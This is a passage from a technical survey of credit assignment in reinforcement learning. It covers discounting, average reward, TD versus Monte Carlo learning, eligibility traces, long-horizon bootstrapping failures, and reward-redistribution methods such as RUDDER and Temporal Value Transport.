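Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain part of this instability. In an endless task, every state's value contains the same constant, the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. In their three-state example, the average reward is 1 and the values at $\gamma = 0.99$ are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between these values matter for choosing actions, and an estimation error of 2% can hide them. Naik and colleagues therefore subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward,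 which reduces the values in the example to about 1, −1 and 0.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested high values of $\gamma$ on simulated robots. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 made most results worse. In a version of the humanoid walking task, the four algorithms' advantage over random play fell by 42% to 75%, though two algorithms improved about eightfold on a swimming task. Centring the rewards improved or preserved performance across the tasks, but a very high $\gamma$ still did some harm.

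### Average reward

An agent in an endless task can instead maximise its average reward per step, without discounting. If the early-choice problem restarts every 101 steps forever, going right raises this average by 1/101 of a point, however late in each round the point arrives. Algorithms for this setting typically learn *differential values*, which measure how much the total future reward from a state exceeds the total expected at the average rate.

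*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that continuing tasks require an objective of this kind. An optimal discounted policy is usually defined as one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in *every* state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate decision for each state. But a neural network usually cannot represent every policy, so it may be unable to represent the optimal one. Suppose the agent must then choose between a policy worth 10 in state A and 2 in state B, and a policy worth 6 in A and 5 in B. Neither is better in both states, so the definition gives no way to choose between them.

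Ranking the two policies requires a weight for each state. Weighting states by where the agent starts gives too much importance to states it may never see again. The natural alternative is to weight them by how often the policy visits them in the long run. If the current state follows this distribution, so does every later state, and the expected reward on each step is the average reward $\bar r$. The weighted discounted value is then $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma$ no longer affects which policy is best. Common algorithms such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising this weighted value, so $\gamma$ still changes what they learn.

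The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Any fixed set of weights would give a well-defined discounted objective, though Naik and colleagues regard that as an extension of the standard problem. The argument also does not apply to episodic tasks, where the return from the start is a natural objective.

Average reward also has drawbacks. Anything that happens only a finite number of times does not affect it, so if the early choice occurs once in an endless life, left and right are equally good. The mathematics is also harder because, as Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), the Bellman update is no longer a contraction and its solution is not unique, since adding a constant to every value gives another solution. Their new algorithm converges to a single solution with data requirements that scale much as they do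 with discounting, but it only evaluates a fixed policy. Neural networks add a further problem, because the agent must estimate the average reward while it learns. In experiments on the Atari game Breakout, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) found that a standard way of updating this estimate can make it unreliable and destabilise learning.

### Undiscounted episodes

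If a task has a definite end, developers can set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards, as they commonly do when training language models. Every reward then counts fully no matter when it arrives, but so does all the noise. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with a lower $\gamma$, even when the true objective has no discounting. Some developers therefore raise $\gamma$ during training, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent.

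Episodes also impose a horizon, because rewards after an episode ends don't count. Wan and colleagues compared humanoid robots trained to maximise reward only until they fell with others trained to keep collecting reward after being put back on their feet, at a small penalty. With one algorithm, the robots trained on single episodes fell about once per 10,000 steps and earned 6.2 points per step, while the others fell about 160 times per 10,000 steps but earned 8.0 points per step. Whether the second policy is better depends on whether a fall is really as minor as the penalty implies.

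### Several discount factors at once

A discount factor can also represent risk. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ values rewards exactly as an undiscounted agent would if each step had a 1% chance of ending the episode. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, consider an agent that does not know the risk. Averaging over an exponential distribution of possible risks gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is the average risk. This weighting, called hyperbolic discounting, fits the measured choices of people and animals better than a fixed $\gamma$ does. With $k = 0.01$, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 9% of its weight, compared with 0.004% at $\gamma = 0.99$.

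The Bellman update does not work directly with hyperbolic weights, because the discount from one step to the next keeps changing. Fedus and colleagues used the identity

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{t}\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

which expresses a hyperbolic weight (here with $k = 1$) as an average of ordinary exponential ones. Their agent learns a separate value for each of several discount factors, each with its own Bellman update, and combines them in a weighted sum.

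This agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. The improvement probably came from learning about several horizons, which apparently helped the network represent the game better internally, rather than from hyperbolic discounting. A second version learned the same values but acted on only one of them, with an ordinary discount factor, and did nearly as well.

Hyperbolic discounting also makes preferences inconsistent over time. With $k = 1$, an agent offered 1 point now or 2 points five steps later takes the 1 point, because the 2 points are worth only 0.33 now. Twenty steps earlier, it would have preferred to wait for the 2 points, because the two options were worth 0.048 and 0.077. In endless tasks, the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so Fedus and colleagues restrict the method to episodic tasks.

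An agent can learn the mixture instead of having it fixed in advance. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a discount factor that varies from state to state, while Samiei and colleagues learn how much weight to give each of ten fixed factors. In their grid worlds, the best look-ahead was 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items but 128 steps for a task with a large, distant reward that disappeared after a time limit. Their agent adapted as the tasks changed, and in every run it learned to collect the large reward in time. In about half the runs on that task, however, it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone, and it did not reliably collect the smaller rewards that remained.

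## Should an agent learn from its own predictions or wait for the outcome?

Whatever the discount factor, an agent has to estimate values from experience. After visiting a state, it moves its estimate for that state part of the way towards a target. In Monte Carlo learning, the target is the return that actually followed:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the estimate is 2, the return is 7 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.5. The agent can't make this update until the episode ends.

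One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. It uses the next reward and replaces the rest of the return with the agent's own estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, $\delta_t$. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts on each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday straight away. A Monte Carlo learner waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers the forecast depending on whether it rains.

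### Both rules on the early-choice problem

Suppose that all estimates in the early-choice problem start at zero and $\gamma = 1$. The first time the agent goes right, the extra point arrives at step 101, and one-step TD raises only the value of the state the agent is in at that step. Each time the agent goes right again, the increase spreads back one more state, so it reaches the first choice only in the 101st such episode. Before then, the agent collects the point 100 times without learning anything about the choice that earned it.

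Even then, very little of the point gets through unless $\alpha$ is 1, because each state passes back only a fraction of it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent has to go right about 1,000 times before its estimate for going right reaches half the correct value.

Monte Carlo learning credits the first choice in the very first episode, but the return also contains all hundred random rewards, with a standard deviation of 10. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for going right keeps fluctuating around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with 0.7 for one-step TD. A Monte Carlo learner can reduce these fluctuations by learning more slowly, however. With $\alpha = 0.011$ its estimate is as steady as the TD estimate, and it gets halfway to the correct value after 64 episodes instead of 1,000. (Theorems published with RUDDER, a method for moving late rewards back in time, make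 both weaknesses precise for delayed rewards in general.)

Waiting for the outcome is therefore better in this problem. Left and right never lead to the same state, so the agent learns nothing about one action from trying the other. If the agent replays the same episodes until its estimates stop changing, both methods estimate each action's value as the average of its returns.

### When predictions make better targets

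Bootstrapping helps when different histories pass through the same states. In another of Sutton's examples, a player reaches an unfamiliar position in a board game, then a familiar one that has led to a loss 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner treats the win as evidence that the unfamiliar position is good. A TD learner moves its estimate towards a 10% chance of winning, which is more accurate because it draws on every earlier game that passed through the bad position.

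This works only if the chance of winning from the bad position doesn't depend on how the player got there. If the bad position always led to a win when the unfamiliar position came first, the TD learner would undervalue the unfamiliar position. It can make similar errors whenever the agent's description of the state leaves out something that matters later.

The choice is a trade between bias and variance. A Monte Carlo target is correct on average, but it is affected by every chance event up to the end of the episode. A one-step TD target is affected by chance in only one step, but it is biased as long as the estimate for the next state is wrong.

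Sutton compared one-step TD, which learns from its own next prediction, with Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the outcome. Each learner estimated the probability that a random walk along a row of seven states would finish on the right. The walks started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until they reached an end. The experiment used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners went over their ten walks repeatedly until their estimates settled, one-step TD had the lowest error and Monte Carlo the highest. Monte Carlo fits the observed outcomes as closely as possible, but with only ten walks those outcomes are partly luck. Sutton proved that one-step TD converges to the values that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. When the learners saw each walk only once, Monte Carlo was still the worst, but a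 compromise between the two methods did best because one-step TD was slow to carry the outcome back to earlier states.

### Looking a few steps ahead

The simplest compromise is the *n-step return*, which uses $n$ observed rewards before switching to an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The $n$-step return is the one-step TD target when $n = 1$ and the Monte Carlo return when $n$ reaches the end of the episode. In the early-choice problem, 10-step returns carry the extra point back to the first choice in 11 episodes, compared with 101 for one-step TD, and each target contains at most ten random rewards, compared with a hundred for Monte Carlo.

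Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put numbers on the trade. Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round the agent runs $m$ episodes from every state, always with the same policy, and replaces each estimate with the average of the $n$-step returns. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and $\Delta_i$ is the largest error in any state's value after round $i$, then with probability at least $1-p$

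$$\Delta_i \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(n/p)}{m}} \;+\; \gamma^n\,\Delta_{i-1}$$

The first term comes from noise in the observed rewards and grows with $n$. The second is error left over from the previous estimates and shrinks as $n$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $m = 3{,}000$ and $p = 0.1$, one-step updates keep 90% of the old error in each round, and the bound levels off at 0.48. Ten-step updates keep only 35%, but the bound levels off at 0.68. It is therefore best to start with long returns and shorten them as the estimates improve. Kearns and Singh found the same pattern in simulations of a five-state ring, where decreasing $n$ over time beat every fixed value they tried.

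These results apply when the agent stores a separate value for each state and evaluates the same policy it follows. One-step learning does much worse when neither condition holds.

### Eligibility traces

Instead of choosing one $n$, an agent can average over all of them. The *λ-return* gives each $n$-step return a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. In an episode that ends at step $T$, the full return takes whatever weight is left:

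$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}\, G_t$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Monte Carlo. In Sutton's random walk, the best $\lambda$ was 0 when training repeated the same data and about 0.3 when it made a single pass. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and Machado, 2024) proves that a weighted average of $n$-step returns has lower variance than any single $n$-step return that shrinks old errors at the same rate.

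Calculated this way, the λ-return is available only at the end of the episode. An *eligibility trace* lets the agent spread the same update over the episode. The agent keeps a number $e(s)$ for each state, starting at zero, and does the following at every step:

1. Multiply every trace by $\gamma\lambda$, then add 1 to the trace of the current state.
2. Observe the reward and the next state, and calculate the TD error $\delta_t$.
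3. Change the value of every state by $\alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s)$.

A surprise at any step thus changes the values of all the states the agent has visited, and recent states change most.

The two methods agree because an $n$-step return is a chain of TD errors. Consider the two-step case:

$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = \big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \gamma\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big] = G_t^{(2)} - V(s_t)$$

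The two terms containing $V(s_{t+1})$ cancel, and the same happens at every link in a longer chain. The TD error $l$ steps ahead therefore appears, multiplied by $\gamma^l$, in every return longer than $l$ steps. The weights of those returns add up to $\lambda^l$, so

$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The factor $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ is the fraction of a state's trace that remains $l$ steps after a visit. For example, take a three-step episode with a single reward of 1 at the end, all values at zero, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. From the first state, the one-step, two-step and full returns are 0, 0 and 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the λ-return is 0.25. With traces, the only nonzero TD error is 1, at the last step, when the first state's trace has decayed to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two methods match exactly if the agent holds its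 values fixed during the episode and applies all the changes at the end, but only approximately if it updates as it goes.

Neuroscientists have found something similar in synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, but the consequences of a movement may take seconds to appear. When the cells on both sides of a synapse are active together, they leave a temporary chemical mark. The synapse changes strength only if a further signal, such as a burst of dopamine, arrives before the mark fades. In experiments, these marks have lasted for seconds, which is far too short to link an action to a reward hours later. But the dopamine signal can move earlier. In monkeys that learned to associate a cue with juice, dopamine cells responded to the juice at first and to the cue after learning, much as TD errors move back towards the earliest reliable predictor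 of a reward.

### Traces for policies, and their limit

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use the same sum to estimate advantages for policy-gradient methods:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this advantage estimate is the observed return minus the critic's estimate for the state, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is a single TD error. Lowering either $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ reduces the influence of distant rewards. Lowering $\gamma$ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted advantage even if the critic is perfect, while lowering $\lambda$ adds bias only if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. With this method, simulated two-legged robots learned to run from experience equivalent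 to one or two weeks of real time.

The same paper measures when an action affects reward with a *response function*, the difference between the expected reward $l$ steps later given the state and action and the expected reward given only the state. In the early-choice problem, with a policy that chooses at random, the response to going right is zero at every delay except 100 steps, where it is half a point. An ideal method would credit the action only for its effect at that delay. A trace with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$ instead assigns credit by how recently the agent acted, regardless of what caused the reward. Before the critic has learned anything, the first choice gets 95% of the random reward at step 2, which it did not affect, and $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of the extra point that it earned.

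Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 preserves 37% of the extra point, but also much more of the noise. An accurate critic would make the trace unnecessary, because the value would jump from 0.5 to 1 as soon as the agent went right, and the first TD error would contain the whole advantage. But the critic has to learn those values from the same delayed reward.

### Why bootstrapping can diverge

Slow learning is not the worst outcome. Bootstrapped values can also grow without limit, even when every reward is zero. Suppose a critic has a single parameter $w$ and estimates the value of state A as $w$ and the value of state B as $2w$. State A leads to B, B ends the episode, and there are no rewards, so the correct $w$ is 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update from A to B changes $w$ by

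$$0.1 \times (0.99 \times 2w - w) = 0.098\,w$$

If $w$ is positive, the update raises the estimate for A towards its target. But it raises the estimate for B twice as much, so the target moves further away. After 100 such updates, $w$ is about 11,000 times as large as at the start.

Three conditions must hold for this to happen. The agent must bootstrap, because the Monte Carlo target for A would be 0. It must use function approximation, in which states share parameters, because if each state had a separate value, updating A would not change the estimate for B. The data must also be *off-policy*, collected under a different policy from the one the agent is evaluating. An agent that followed its own policy would visit B after every visit to A, and each update at B would cut $w$ by 40%, more than undoing the growth. Off-policy data may include many visits to A and almost none to B. Researchers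 call this combination the *deadly triad*. It removes the guarantee of convergence, though it does not always cause divergence.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) tested one-step TD in a simulated maze that takes a humanoid robot thousands of steps to cross. The reward was −1 or 0 at every step, so no correct value could be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs, the average estimate rose above zero and grew beyond 900. This happened even though the agents calculated their targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, a common safeguard against targets moving too quickly.

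### One billion transitions

Bootstrapping can fail on long tasks even without such an explosion. Park, Frans and colleagues tested whether enough data would overcome the problem in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. For each of four simulated robot tasks, they generated up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were rearranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and crossing the humanoid maze. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. The same methods generally did well on versions with two cubes or fewer buttons, so the way the researchers collected the data probably didn't cause the failures.

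To isolate the effect of the horizon, they used a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point for each step until it reaches the end. Unlike in the silent lock described earlier, the agent can see its current state, and the dataset covers every state and action evenly, so the agent doesn't need to explore and only has to learn which action is correct in each state.

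Park and colleagues trained deep networks on this lock with one-step and 64-step targets. Performance fell faster with one-step targets as the lock grew longer. Both kinds of network matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step networks' values were much further from the correct ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

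*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows why a network can match its targets closely and still be badly wrong. Along a fixed path, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end. If each of 4,096 estimates is 0.01 above its target, the first is about 41 points too high. With 64-step targets, only 64 errors add up, so the same mismatch makes the first estimate 0.64 points too high.

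If the one-step errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the horizon, or by a factor of about 3 between 512 and 4,096 states. Even if they all had the same sign, the total would grow only eightfold. When Xu and colleagues repeated the lock experiment, the error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold over that range. The individual one-step errors must therefore have become much larger too, so adding up errors is only part of what goes wrong in long tasks.

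These results reverse the ranking in Kearns and Singh's bound, where one-step updates do best given enough data. In their setting, more data can make the error at each link arbitrarily small, and a discount factor below 1 shrinks any error passed on. But a neural network leaves some error at every link, and the lock experiment used no discounting.

On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues also tried networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the size of smaller ones. These took eight days to train and did better on some tasks, but still failed on the task with eight cubes. Switching the original network to $n$-step returns often helped more. Nine other kinds of change, including transformers, larger batches and five times as much training, generally worked less well.

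### SHARSA

Park and colleagues argue that a long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, because the best action may depend in complicated ways on a distant goal. Their method, SHARSA, therefore shortens the horizon for both values and policies. One network learns from the dataset to propose subgoals, which are states the agent could reach $n$ steps later. The agent samples several and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A second network, trained to imitate the dataset, chooses actions to reach it. The values are learned from $n$-step returns, so each update covers the $n$ steps from one subgoal to the next.

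SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Some of that progress came from using subgoals in the policy. On the eight-cube task, a method that only imitated the data and learned no values improved once it used subgoals, while methods without subgoals struggled to succeed at all. No method mastered all four tasks even with a billion transitions, and more data did not always help.

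Multi-step returns don't solve the basic problem either. *Transitive RL* (2025) points out that they only divide the horizon by a constant, so a lock 64 times as long still has 64 times as many links. It proposes joining estimates for the two halves of a path instead. If each round of learning doubles the distance covered, 4,096 steps take 12 rounds. This method works only for goal-reaching tasks.

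### Mistakes in the data

An $n$-step target also depends on what the agent in the dataset did next. Suppose the agent takes the correct action in state 4,000 of the 4,096-state lock but makes a mistake ten steps later and goes back to the start. The correct value of the first action is about −96, because the end is 96 steps away, but the 64-step target is about −4,100 because it includes the return to the start. A one-step target is unaffected because it stops before the mistake. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that it is unclear which policy the values describe when multi-step returns come from offline data.

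Xu and colleagues give an approximate formula for the two effects together. If $L$ is the average squared difference between the estimates and their $n$-step targets, and $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions, the error at the start of an episode of $H$ steps satisfies

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

With $H = 1{,}000$ and $L = 0.01$, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. Using 10-step targets reduces the error to 1.3 if the recorded actions are on average 0.001 points worse than the policy's own, but raises it to 9.1 if they are 0.01 points worse.

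Small flaws in the data caused similar problems in the experiments. In Xu and colleagues' version of the lock, 64-step learning worked well on perfect data but failed once any of the recorded sequences contained wrong actions, even when 88% of the sequences had none. In the humanoid maze, Abraham and colleagues found success rates of 0% with one-step targets, 38.4% with 4-step targets and 6.1% with 64-step targets.

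Both groups tried to use long sequences without copying the mistakes in them. Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step update but add penalties, because the best policy must do at least as well, on average, as any recorded sequence of actions. One penalty raises an action's estimated value when it is lower than the rewards that followed plus the estimated value of the state reached, but does not lower it after a bad sequence. Another lowers later values that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones. With sequences of 64 steps, this raised the success rate in the maze to 75.7%. In highly random environments, a lucky sequence can push a value too high, but the method still did at least as well as one-step TD at every noise level tested.

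Xu and colleagues extend a target one step at a time, continuing through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Their method had the lowest error on the lock at every length, and it succeeded on 74% of attempts across six groups of robot tasks, compared with 49% for 8-step TD and 62% for Abraham and colleagues' method. Although targets could cover up to 16 steps, 77% covered only one and none covered more than six. The improvement therefore came from extending the right targets, with very little from looking far ahead. The method relies on the critic to recognise good actions, which a poor critic may not do.

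### What a shorter horizon can hide

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that shortening the horizon can destroy the information needed to find the best policy, however much data the agent has. In one of their examples, the first action determines whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0, and everything in between looks the same. If training uses only short segments taken from between the first action and the reward, the segments are identical for both actions, so no algorithm can determine which action is better. In another example, the better action can't be identified because the agent's representation of the state erases the difference between the two paths.

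In another example, a short window misleads the agent much as a low discount factor can. A greedy action earns 1 point each time but leads to a final penalty that outweighs all these gains. An agent that adds up rewards only within the window never counts the penalty, so it learns to be greedy.

The proof assumes either that the agent ignores everything after the window or that its data leave out the choice that mattered, so it does not cover every way of shortening the horizon. An $n$-step return ends with an estimate of all later rewards, so a late penalty can propagate back from window to window, provided that the state records whether the agent has been greedy. The $n$-step methods that Park and colleagues tested include such an estimate, and Nidadala and Guthi present their result as a complement to that work rather than a refutation. Their result applies most directly to models trained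 on short excerpts of episodes with no value estimate at the end.

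## Can credit go straight to the action that earned the reward?

Traces and $n$-step returns pass credit back through every step between a reward and its cause. Other methods try to credit the responsible action directly, by predicting the return, searching the agent's memory, or working out how likely each action was given what happened later. In each case the agent has to learn something else first, and a long delay often makes that hard to learn too.

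### Rewarding changes in the forecast

Suppose a chess program has a 50% chance of winning and makes a move that raises it to 70%. If a win is worth 1 point, the program could receive 0.2 points for the move immediately. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method based on this idea. An action's value has two parts, the expected reward for the current step and the expected sum of all later rewards. Late rewards make the second part hard to estimate, so RUDDER moves rewards to earlier steps, aiming to make the second part zero. An action's value would then be the average reward that immediately follows it.

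RUDDER treats all the rewards in an episode as a single payment at the end, then spreads that payment over the steps. This never changes an episode's total, so every policy keeps the same expected return and the best policies remain the best. A bad redistribution can slow learning down, but it does not change what the agent should learn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that, without discounting, the expected later rewards are zero exactly when the redistributed reward $\tilde r_t$ satisfies

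$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\tilde r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t\,\right] = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Each action receives the change in expected return since the previous action, and the first action receives all of $Q^{\pi}(s_1,a_1)$. Later rewards average zero because an accurate forecast already accounts for any predictable change.

In the early-choice problem, the ideal redistribution gives 1 point at step 1 for going right and nothing for going left. The random rewards stay where they were, and the extra point at step 101 disappears. One episode of each action would then show which is better.

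The values in the formula come from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which reads the episode and predicts the total return at every step. The redistributed reward is the difference between successive predictions. Any error left at the end is added as a final correction, so the redistributed rewards sum to the actual return.

But the network first has to learn the value of going right. If its input includes only the states, it still needs 800 episodes of each action. Redistribution saves data here only if the input also shows where the noise comes from. Suppose the input includes each random reward as it arrives, and the network has already learned to add them up. By step 100 it can compute the whole return except the last reward, which has a standard deviation of 1. About 8 episodes of each action are then enough to show that the last reward depends on the first choice.

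Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a similar sequence in their experiments. Errors in late predictions, where the return was less uncertain, trained the network to store key early events. Its prediction then changed at the step where it stored the event, so that step received the reward.

Another problem is that later states often record what the agent did. The network could read the early choice from the final state without connecting it to step 1. RUDDER therefore gives the network the *changes* between successive states. If the agent picks up a key, for example, the change appears only at that step.

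### RUDDER's learning times and Atari scores

The Choice, one of RUDDER's tests, closely resembles the early-choice problem. The first action determines whether the agent earns a bonus at the end. The agent then moves at random between states, some of which add to or subtract from the final reward. The network receives these states as input, so it can learn how much of the return was due to luck. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to learn the right first action, over 100 trials.

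| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depended on the delay, while Monte Carlo took 73,243 episodes at a delay of 50. The advantage is large but not exponential, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest it is. Q-learning took 2.6 times as long at a delay of 20 as at 10. If its learning time had kept growing by that factor every ten steps, it would have taken about 1.15 million episodes at a delay of 40, but it took 466,531. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay, but over this range the learning times look more like a power of the delay.

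Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and trained both versions on 52 Atari games. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23, which is close to an even split. The improvement was much clearer on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
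| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

Some scores fell sharply, from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero. Most failures came from the return predictor. In Hero it produced rewards for irrelevant events, and in Qbert it overfitted to the first levels. In Montezuma's Revenge both versions scored zero because they never found a reward to redistribute. To save computing time, the researchers trained the predictor on segments of about 500 steps rather than whole games, which limited how far back it could learn to assign credit. In Skiing, where the important penalty comes at the end of a long run, RUDDER made no difference.

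### Shaping and later decompositions

Potential-based shaping, an older approach, adds bonuses to the original rewards instead of moving them. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the agent receives

$$r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, the bonuses in an episode always add up to $-\Phi(s_1)$. The agent's actions can't change this sum, so the best policy stays the same.

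Suppose the potential in the early-choice problem is 1 after the agent goes right and 0 everywhere else. Going right then earns a point immediately, and the agent loses that point at step 101, just as the original extra point arrives. With this potential, shaping works as well as ideal redistribution. But the potential equals the value of each state after the choice, which is what the agent is trying to learn. If the potential is less accurate, the late point and the deduction don't cancel, and part of the delay remains.

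Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with reward shaping on a grid where only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the task in about 1,050 episodes. Standard shaping took 170,000 to 190,000, even with potentials derived from RUDDER's network, and Q-learning without shaping took 187,000. The best shaping variant took about 36,000. The comparison left out Monte Carlo learning, which the researchers say solves this task very quickly.

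RUDDER's ideal reward also mixes the effect of the action with luck. When the only reward comes at the end, the formula splits into

$$\underbrace{V^{\pi}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{luck}} \;+\; \underbrace{Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)}_{\text{advantage}}$$

The first part shows whether the environment moved the agent to a better state than expected. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a later method by Pan and Schölkopf (2024) learns the two parts separately by fitting their sum to the observed return.

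Other decomposition methods assume that the return is a sum of hidden rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. Ren and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on simulated robots that received no reward until the end of episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The assumption suits such tasks because the final reward is the total of ordinary step-by-step rewards. It would be less useful in the early-choice problem. Every state after step 1 records the choice, so the method could spread the extra point over a hundred later states and fit the returns as well as it would by crediting the first action.

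### Sending value through memory

Hung and colleagues, whose noise formula appears earlier, used the agent's memory to decide where credit should go. Their agent stores a compressed record of every step and searches these records when it predicts future rewards or chooses an action. Their learning rule, Temporal Value Transport, treats a strong recall as a sign that the recalled moment mattered. If the agent strongly recalls earlier steps at step $t'$, the rule adds an artificial reward to each earlier step $t$:

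$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}(t)\,\hat V(s_{t'+1})$$

Here $w_{t'}(t)$ is the share of attention that the recall gives to step $t$, $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\alpha$ is a discount applied once per recall, regardless of how many steps lie in between. The rule skips steps that are fewer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps before the recall, where ordinary learning already works.

In a key-to-door task, for example, the agent sometimes picks up the key by chance. Later, at the door, recalling whether it has the key helps it predict the reward. This recall sends value back to the moment it picked up the key, so the agent learns to pick it up deliberately.

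Two visual tasks separate remembering from assigning credit. In the passive version, the agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the same colour from four squares for 10 points. It sees the colour without having to act, so it only needs to remember it. The memory agent solved this task even without Temporal Value Transport and with a discount factor of 0.96, which gives a look-ahead of less than two seconds. It needed about the same number of episodes for delays from 0 to 60 seconds.

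In the active version, the agent has to look for the square in a two-room maze long before finding it brings any reward. Memory agents with discount factors close to 1 learned to search when apples were worth nothing, but they all failed when each apple was worth 5 points. Memory agents with a discount factor of 0.96 averaged about 4.5 points out of 10 in the final phase, compared with 2.5 for random guessing, because they sometimes saw the square by accident. The agent with Temporal Value Transport reliably searched for the square, and it also succeeded when the researchers extended the distraction to 60 seconds, or about 900 steps.

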